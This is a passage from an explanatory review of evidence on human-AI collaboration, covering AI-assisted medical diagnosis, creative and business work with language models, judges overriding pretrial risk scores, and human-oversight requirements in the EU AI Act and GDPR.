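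Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details, as a doctor would. Testing this requires real people. When the researchers had language models play the patients instead, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario did not predict how well people did on it.

### Combining the answers with a formula

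In all these studies, a person had to judge the AI's advice. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) removed that step in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had already submitted for 2,133 written cases on an online platform, and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. The physicians and models did not see each other's answers, and a program combined their lists.

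The program first translated different names for the same disease into a standard medical code. It then gave each diagnosis a score based on its position in each list:

$$\text{score of a diagnosis} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{r_i}$$

Here *r* is the diagnosis's rank in list *i*, and *w* is a weight that reflects how accurate the list's source was on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

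Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks pneumonia first and a lung clot second, and a doctor with a weight of 1 ranks the clot first. Pneumonia scores 1.2, and the clot scores 1.2/2 + 1 = 1.6. The doctor's first choice wins despite the model's higher weight, because the clot also gets 0.6 points as the model's second choice.

Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. The combination also beat physicians working alone, and groups that mixed physicians with models beat groups of only physicians or only models. There was no such synergy in the trials where doctors were in charge.

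It was possible because physicians sometimes identified the right diagnosis when the models missed it. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. When both were wrong, they usually gave different wrong diagnoses. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tend to be spread across many diagnoses, while right answers accumulate on one. The models agreed more with one another than with physicians, especially on wrong answers, so a physician was more likely than another model to catch a model's error.

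Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, mathematically modeled how people and computer programs identified objects in noisy images. They treated each partner's opinion as a signal with random error. The correlation ρ measures how closely two partners' errors move together. It was about 0.7 between two people and between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

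For two equally good partners, the best way of combining their opinions strengthens the signal by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If the correlation ρ is 1, the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing, because it repeats every error of the first. At lower values of ρ, each partner's opinion more often offsets the other's errors. For example, two partners who each choose correctly among 16 options 60% of the time would together be correct about 66% of the time if ρ were 0.7, and about 73% if it were 0.4.

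The formula's task is easier than a doctor's because it has data on each source's accuracy in past cases and no initial opinion of its own to favor. Zöller and colleagues also warn that their results are probably an upper bound on the gain in practice, because the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones. They did not test whether doctors would follow the combined list.

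### When the AI is far ahead

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them gained least from adding a physician. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that found a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of experts who question one another (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The AI and the doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

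Park (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), adds that the hard cases numbered 304 and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them. The report also cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams.

The published comparisons are between doctors and the AI, so they can't show how the two would do together. The model by Steyvers and colleagues gives a rough idea. If *k* is the strength of the doctor's signal divided by that of the AI's, the best possible combination changes the AI's signal by a factor of

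$$\sqrt{\frac{1+k^2-2k\rho}{1-\rho^2}}$$

This equals 1 when *k* = ρ. A doctor whose signal is 40% as strong as the AI's therefore adds nothing if their errors have a 0.4 correlation. A somewhat stronger doctor adds something, even when the AI is far better. The table assumes this 0.4 correlation and 100 equally plausible diagnoses per case. The specialist is hypothetical.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Best combination |
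|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, hard cases | 36% | 83% | 85% |
| Generalist, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 84% |
| Specialist, hard cases | 60% | 83% | 89% |

Human judgment could thus still add accuracy, but only a little for the generalists on the hard cases. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The generalist adds nothing on the hard cases if there are ten plausible diagnoses, and about four points if there are a thousand. The two-point gain in the first row also disappears if the correlation is 0.6 instead of 0.4. That gain also requires nearly ideal weighting, since giving the generalist and the AI equal weight would lower accuracy to about 79%, below the AI alone.

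A doctor who reviews the AI's answers is unlikely to weight them that well. To improve on an AI that is right 83% of the time, the doctor must be about five times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to replace a given right one with a wrong one. The small gain also depends on doctors still diagnosing well without AI, which may become harder if relying on it erodes their skills.

The AI's lead may be smaller in real clinics. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues report from this review that language models beat the human comparison group in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Most of those models were weaker than today's,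 but written cases do leave out part of the work, because someone has already examined the patient, noticed the relevant signs and recorded them clearly.

People may therefore contribute more by supplying information than by second-guessing the diagnosis. Bean and colleagues' study shows that an AI can be much less accurate when the person describing symptoms leaves some out. A doctor or nurse who takes a careful history could prevent much of that loss. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the AI will have to work with whatever information people collect.

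## Writing, ideas and business problems

The quality of a story or a product idea is a matter of judgment, unlike the accuracy of a diagnosis. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI teams did relatively better on creation tasks like these than on decisions, but the 2026 update no longer reports this difference. Experiments with writers, consultants and product developers have shown that AI often improves people's creative work, but few have tested whether people improve AI's creative work.

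### Why creative work might favor teams

The usual argument for synergy in creative work is that the person may be better at some parts of a task and the AI at others. These parts could include thinking of product ideas, choosing one and writing it up in detail.

Suppose that the quality of the finished product is the sum of the quality of its parts, and that the person would score *h* and the AI *a* on each part *i*. A team that gives every part to the better partner does at least as well as either partner alone:

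$$\sum_i \max(h_i,\,a_i)\;\ge\;\max\Big(\sum_i h_i,\;\sum_i a_i\Big)$$

For example, a person might score 7 for the idea and 4 for the write-up, while the AI scores 5 for the idea and 8 for the write-up. The person alone scores 11, the AI alone 13, and a team that uses the person's idea and the AI's write-up scores 15.

A team that divides a task into parts only has to know who is generally better at each part. It doesn't have to work out when the AI is wrong, as a doctor reviewing a diagnosis does. But the gain disappears if one partner is better at everything, and it shrinks if the parts don't fit together, for instance because the AI turns an unusual idea into a conventional proposal. In the 2026 data of Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did about equally well on creation tasks. That leaves plenty of room for synergy if the two are strong at different parts, and very little if they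 aren't.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. About half did an exercise that GPT-4 could handle, and the rest did one that the researchers had chosen to be beyond its ability.

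In the first exercise, which had 18 steps, the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. According to the 2023 working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher than those without it.

In the second exercise, the consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet's figures were misleading without details from the notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

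The researchers call the boundary of the AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because the AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. The consultants with GPT-4 evidently had trouble noticing that their task was beyond the AI's abilities.

The exercises differed both in the kind of work and in whether GPT-4 could do it, so the results don't show that AI helps with creative work and hurts analysis. The brand exercise also had one correct answer, which makes it closer to a decision task than a creation task.

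The study did not test GPT-4 alone in any of its three groups. The shoe exercise shows a large augmentation effect, but GPT-4 might have scored just as well without a consultant. The brand exercise rules out synergy even without an AI-alone group, because the consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it.

*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, but generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year when the experiment took place (Harvard Business School, 2026). GPT-4 was about three years old by the time of publication, and current models can do many things it couldn't. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to which tasks AI can't do today, but it is better evidence of what happens when people use AI for a task it can't do.

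### Product ideas at Procter and Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a second field experiment by some of the same researchers, conducted between May and July 2024 with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter and Gamble. Participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and the company promised to show the best proposals to the units' leaders.

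The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators who didn't know which group had written a proposal rated its quality from 1 to 10. The table shows how each group's quality differed from that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

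| Group | Proposals | Quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 381 words |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 412 words |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 words |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 words |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and used half the staff time. Once people had AI, adding a colleague brought almost no further gain. The evidence that AI helped pairs is weaker, because the difference between pairs with and without it could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

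Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much of the gain came from better thinking. People with AI also received an hour of training in using it on this kind of problem and a set of recommended prompts. Their proposals were more than twice as long, and evaluators may have rewarded useful detail or taken length as a sign of care.

The experiment is unusual in measuring the stages of the work separately. Everyone wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the ideas but did not make people better at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. People with AI still chose better ideas overall, because they had better ones to choose from.

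This fits the argument about parts, with AI stronger at producing ideas and people at judging them. It suggests having AI write the ideas and a pair of people choose among them without its help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't test that, and pairs might find it harder to judge ideas they hadn't thought of themselves.

AI also reduced the difference between professions. When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Employees who rarely worked on new products also benefited. Working alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs that included a more experienced colleague.

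Like the consultants' experiment, this one had no AI-alone arm.

### Creativity across 28 studies

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They made three comparisons.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone against people alone | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Creativity of people with AI against people alone | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
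| Diversity of ideas from people with AI against people alone | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The first row shows a tie overall, but results differed greatly between tasks. AI scored 0.86 higher than people on the alternate uses test, a standard exercise in thinking of unusual uses for an object such as a brick, but people scored 0.72 higher in creative writing. AI scored well above laypeople but slightly below participants with an academic background.

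Publication bias may also explain the tie. The small studies tend to favor people, and when Holzner and colleagues used trim-and-fill to add 24 apparently missing results, the average moved to 0.36 in the AI's favor. They found no such imbalance in the second comparison.

The gain in the second row came mainly from laypeople, at 0.65. Participants from universities and businesses showed no detectable benefit, but the interval for business participants is wide enough to include the gain at Procter and Gamble.

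None of the three comparisons is between people with AI and AI alone. Subtracting the first row from the second suggests that people with AI would outperform AI alone by about 0.32, but with the adjusted figure of 0.36 in the first row, they would do worse by 0.09. Neither estimate is reliable, because the two rows come mostly from different experiments, but which does better evidently depends on how one treats publication bias. Holzner and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Lee and Chung, in which adding human input to AI-generated content brought no significant gain.

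### Better stories that resemble one another

The loss of diversity is the largest effect in the table. It is based on only six results from four studies, but it stayed clearly negative when the researchers left out any one of them.

In one of the four studies, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, either unaided or with the option of getting one idea or up to five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than unaided ones, but the stories written with AI were more similar to one another.

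Suppose a hundred people each write a story set at sea, and a chatbot suggests some version of a map found in a bottle to thirty of them. Each of the thirty may write a better story than they would have alone, but someone who reads all hundred will tire of the repeated idea. No single writer has a reason to reject it, because they see that their own story has improved but don't see how much it resembles the others.

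Whether this matters depends on what the products are for. A student who needs one good story loses nothing. A company that collects many ideas to find one outstanding idea may lose a lot, because similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together. If the quality of *n* ideas follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two ideas have a correlation of *r*, the expected quality of the best one is

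$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

where *c* depends only on the number of ideas and is about 1.87 for twenty. Say AI raises the average by 0.27 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis. If it also raises the correlation from zero to about 0.27, the best of twenty ideas is no better than before. With a hundred ideas, a correlation of about 0.20 is enough to cancel the gain.

The diversity scores can't be used to estimate *r* because they measure how similar ideas are in meaning, not in quality. At Procter and Gamble, the gap between each participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with AI as without it. This is only mildly reassuring, because it compares the five ideas of one person or pair, and diversity is lost when many people use the same model.

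### Letting the person or the model lead

The loss may depend on how people use the AI. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, randomly assigned 486 people to one of five ways of finding a new use for a car part, such as a camera or a sensor. All the AI groups used GPT-4.1.

In the model-led group, participants typed an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote it into a full proposal that they could edit. In two human-led groups, participants did most of the work of developing the idea. In one, the model suggested changes. In the other, it used analogies to prompt new ideas and then asked questions about the one the participant chose. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot and a fifth had no AI.

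Four people from the innovation department of a large car manufacturer rated each idea's originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. An idea's diversity is

$$d_i = 1-\cos\left(\mathbf{e}_i,\ \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{-i}\right)$$

where **e** is the idea's embedding and **ē** is the average embedding of all the other ideas in its group. An idea that closely resembles the rest scores near zero. Participants also rated how far the idea felt like their own, from 1 to 7, and how demanding the work was, from 0 to 100.

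| Help from the AI | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only questions and rewriting produced significantly better ideas than working without AI. Rewriting gave the highest quality for the least effort, but the least variety. Questions gave most of that improvement without reducing variety, and participants felt more ownership of their ideas than those in the rewriting group. Maier and colleagues argue that ownership matters because someone has to be motivated enough to put an idea into practice.

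The ordinary chatbot, which most people use, didn't improve quality. Its users produced varied ideas, but partly because some of them ignored the limits of the task, so a high diversity score isn't always a good sign.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 640 people, who invented products for British students that would sell for under £40. Questions and rewriting again improved quality, by 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations, and questions again led to more variety than rewriting in a single step. But the ordinary chatbot led to more variety than questions did, and when the model led in several steps, the ideas were not significantly less varied than with questions. The safest conclusion is that a single rewrite makes ideas more alike, and that more than one design can avoid this.

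### Ads tested on the public

In most of these experiments, judges scored written proposals. Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) also measured how the public responded. More than 2,000 participants each worked with either another person or an AI agent that could chat, write text and create images. They made about 11,000 advertisements for a think tank.

People working with AI made more ads each and wrote better text than people working in pairs, but the pairs produced better images. The researchers then ran a selection of the ads online, with about five million displays, and ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Ads with better text and ads with better images both attracted more clicks.

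This is some of the best support for the argument about parts, because each kind of team did better on a different half of the ad. An AI that wrote the text and a person who handled the image might have beaten both kinds of team. But the experiment only compared AI partners with human partners and had no arm with AI working alone. Image generators have also improved a great deal since then, so the human advantage in images may be gone.

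### Synergy without an AI-alone arm

None of the experiments with consultants, product developers, idea writers or advertisers scored work produced by the AI alone. The closest comparison is the rewriting group in the car experiment, whose participants contributed at most ten words. In 90% of a sample of 20 conversations, they accepted the model's version without developing it further. Their ideas scored at least as high as those of any group in which people did more of the work. Their lead over the group that answered questions is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the additional human effort raised quality.

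Reviewing earlier work, Maier and colleagues note that language models often do as well on creative tasks alone as when paired with people. Together with Lee and Chung's result, this suggests that synergy was uncommon in creative work even with models that are now several years old. The evidence is thin, though, and mostly concerns short ideas. It applies less to creative writing, where people still outperformed AI in the meta-analysis and so had more to contribute.

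The judges' ratings are a further source of doubt. In the car experiment, the average of the four experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which implies a correlation of only about 0.27 between any two experts. Such noise makes real differences look smaller. Without it, the advantage of rewriting over no AI would be about 0.71 standard deviations instead of 0.55. The noise could also easily hide a real difference between a team and an AI.

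The same judges can also rank products differently depending on what they are asked. In the second experiment, students rated the products' quality and how likely they would be to buy them. Products that the model had rewritten in one step scored well on quality but averaged 2.24 on likelihood of purchase, compared with 2.34 for products that people had invented without AI and 2.51 for products from the group that answered questions. The purchase ratings were exploratory, but they raise the possibility that a polished description impresses people more than the product itself.

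A fair AI-alone arm would also have to reflect how many ideas AI can produce. Dell'Acqua and colleagues limited every participant in the Procter and Gamble experiment to five ideas, deliberately removing the advantage of generating more. An AI without that limit could write hundreds and develop the most promising. A person's main contribution might then be to choose among them, but participants with AI failed to pick their best idea nearly two-thirds of the time, even with only five to choose from.

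## Judges who may override a risk score

After an arrest, an American judge usually has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, the judge sees a computed risk score and may follow or override its recommendation, so pretrial release is an everyday example of human review of an algorithm. Two large studies tested what the judge's discretion adds, with conflicting results. In one city, about 90% of judges did worse than the score alone would have, while in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges did better than the score alone.

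### The outcomes nobody sees

The scores predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends. Each score is a simple sum of points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, much like Burgess's 1928 parole tally. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail, or order detention.

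To evaluate these decisions, researchers need to know who would have misbehaved if released, and they cannot observe this for anyone who stayed in jail. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. The court's records don't show how many of the 20 people in jail would have done the same. If 10 would have, the judge chose well, but if only one would have, choosing at random would have been better.

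This gap, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, also affects the score, because the score would have released some of the people the judge detained. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) calculates that the share of judges who do worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

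### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The judges generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the risk scores, a recommendation, and facts that the formula does not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. The formula recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

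The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because the court's rotating shifts assign cases to judges almost at random. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The lenient judges' records show how defendants behave when released, including those a strict judge would have jailed. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if judges released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the formula would have performed at any release rate.

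They then compared each judge *j* with the formula at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the judge's released defendants who misbehaved. *M<sub>s(j)</sub>* is the share who would have misbehaved if the formula had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The comparison penalizes judges for choosing riskier people to release than the formula would, but not for being lenient.

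Overrides raised the misconduct rate for 90% of the judges (standard error 6 points), and the average increase was 2.4 percentage points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released people at random.

That last figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It also implies, strangely, that the judges as a group jailed safer people than they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved once released, the rate among those jailed would have been only about 9%. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points. If the true rate were 16.7%, about 21% of those jailed would have misbehaved, and the judges would look better than chance.

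The formula is not a very good predictor either. At a release rate of 84.5%, 13.8% of the people it released would have misbehaved, less than a percentage point below the rate under the random rule. A more sophisticated machine-learning model did slightly better, and 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

In the study, 10% of judges did better than the formula alone, which meets one of the two requirements for synergy. The other is that judges do better with the score than without it, which the study could not test because every judge saw the score.

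### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others and used the facts in it in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts it leaves out. When Angelova and colleagues predicted each group's decisions from the formula's inputs alone, the predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates for the two groups. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' actual decisions were worse than predicted.

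The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is a strong indicator of risk. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to require money for release. The better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

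Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant information. Judges sometimes heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, usually after a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates did not change.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because most judges decided too few cases to be rated reliably. But the differences in skill do seem to last. If a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the formula's, the judge's rate in later cases was 0.69 points worse on average. Experience did not predict skill. The only background characteristic the researchers tested that did was a past career in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better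 judges.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, which scientists developed from past cases with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. A county rule turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Some defendants pay cash bail, so it does not always lead to jail.

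The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge would see the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. The table is derived from their counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Score alone |
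|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Released when the score recommended bail | 57% | 48% | – |
| Imposed bail when the score recommended release | 15% | 11% | – |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it somewhat more often, but they imposed cash bail just as often and were no more accurate. Similarly, Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing.

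### Comparing three decision-makers with two groups

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released, and a false negative is the release of someone who does cause trouble. They add the two together:

$$\text{loss} = \text{false negatives} + \ell \times \text{false positives}$$

where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a mistaken release.

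Researchers can count false negatives directly but not false positives. They can still work out how much the number of false positives changes when judges see the score. Because cases are randomly assigned, the share of defendants who would cause no trouble is about the same whether or not judges see the score, and judges either release each of these defendants or impose bail. If judges with the score release two more of these defendants per hundred cases, they impose unnecessary bail on two fewer.

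The score never decided a case alone, so its performance can only be narrowed down to a range. When the score's recommendation matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. In the cases where judges were not shown the score, they released 195 people for whom it recommended bail and imposed bail on 89 for whom it recommended release.

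Suppose 20 of the 195 were later arrested for violence. The judge would have been wrong about those 20, and the score about the other 175. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done. Even if none of them would have been violent, the most favorable assumption for the score, it would have made 175 − 20 − 89 = 66 more errors than the judge. If all 89 would have been violent, it would have made 175 − 20 + 89 = 244 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range further with data from the other group.

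The score alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judges did, with no significant difference in mistaken releases. For violent crime, judges working without the score were better than the score alone if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those thresholds it was unclear which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any value tested, from 0.01 to 100.

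This way of counting errors is hard on any strict decision-maker. If a defendant will cause trouble with probability *p*, bail is the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

If both kinds of error count equally, imposing bail to prevent violent crime reduces errors only when a defendant's risk is above 50%, which almost nobody reaches. Only 5% of the cases involved a new violent arrest. Even if 10% of defendants would have been violent after release, releasing everyone would be wrong 10% of the time, while imposing bail on 25% would be wrong at least 15% of the time. A good part of the score's poor result on violence therefore comes from how often it recommended bail, and not necessarily from misjudging who was more dangerous. Some of those recommendations were also meant to prevent missed court dates or other crimes.

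The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It, too, imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

### Why the studies disagree

Judges in Dane County rejected 48% of the recommendations for bail and 11% of those for release, close to the 54% and 12% in the city. Override rates therefore can't explain why the score did better in one study and the judges did better in the other.

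The studies differ mainly in what they compared. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their result depends only on how well the formula ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county issued them, including the threshold at which its rule switches from release to bail. A formula could rank defendants better than judges do and still lead to worse decisions in Dane County because that threshold is too strict. If so, the county could keep the score and change the rule.

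The studies also treat unnecessary detention differently, for the same reason. The Dane County study gave it an explicit weight, and the score performed worse as that weight rose. The city study used each judge's release rate to reflect how much weight that judge gave it, so the comparison did not weigh it separately. The city study also combined missed court dates and new arrests into one outcome, while the Dane County study analyzed each separately. Finally, the city study counted people who paid bail as released, while the Dane County study counted any unneeded cash bail as an error.

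The formulas were different too. The city's was developed and tested on its own defendants and updated several times, which may have made it more accurate there.

Dane County's judges may also have had more information than the city's. In the city, the prosecutor almost never attended the hearing and the public defender said little. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in bail and a public defender argued for release. The presiding official called it "a close call" and followed the score. Arguments like these can give a judge good reasons to override a risk score, but neither study tested this explanation.

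### Blame, elections and race

Judges may follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much a judge stands to lose from a decision. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if a formula recommended it.

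*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while errors shift from one group to another. If judges who start using a score impose unnecessary bail on five more black defendants and five fewer white ones, their accuracy does not change. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a pattern of this kind in laboratory experiments in 2019, with online workers in place of judges. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), people who had help from a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. The same paper notes that Dressel and Farid, in a similar experiment,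 did not find that race influenced people's predictions. Online workers have no legal training and no defendant in front of them, so the size of the effect among judges is unknown.

In Dane County, showing judges the score did not significantly change their errors for either white or non-white defendants, though the study could have missed a modest difference in groups of this size. Following the score alone would have led to especially many unnecessary bail orders for non-white defendants, even though race is not one of its inputs.

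In the city, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the formula in release rates for people of equal risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. But when a judge had just heard about a violent crime by someone awaiting trial, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants.

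## What the evidence means for human checkpoints

A judge who may override a risk score is one example of a human checkpoint. The European Union has written similar arrangements into law for many other uses of AI, on the assumption that decisions are safer when a person can overrule the machine. The effect on safety depends on how many of the machine's errors the person corrects, how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones, and how much harm each mistake does.

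### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that help to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

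The article also mentions automation bias, or overreliance on automated output, and requires providers to help overseers remember that they may trust the system too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles per hour and how managers treat a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI. Those decisions probably matter more than any warning in the provider's manual.

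Knowing about a bias doesn't always help people avoid it. The people who judged hotel reviews for Cabrera and colleagues learned which kinds of review the AI usually got wrong, but this did not improve their judgments of those reviews. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence of how many errors overseers catch, and technical standards could specify how to produce it, but most of those standards don't exist yet.

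The missing standards are also one reason Article 14 does not apply yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and legislators then postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

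When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently rejected half of the false matches and 2% of the true ones, together they would stop 75% of the false matches and about 4% of the true ones. They would stop fewer false matches if the same resemblances tended to fool both. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users of such systems.

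The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a related right in Article 22, which Green (2021) quotes in a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation, adopted in 2016, allows exceptions, for instance when the person has consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization might try to avoid the rule by employing someone who approves whatever the system recommends.

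### Green's criticism of oversight rules

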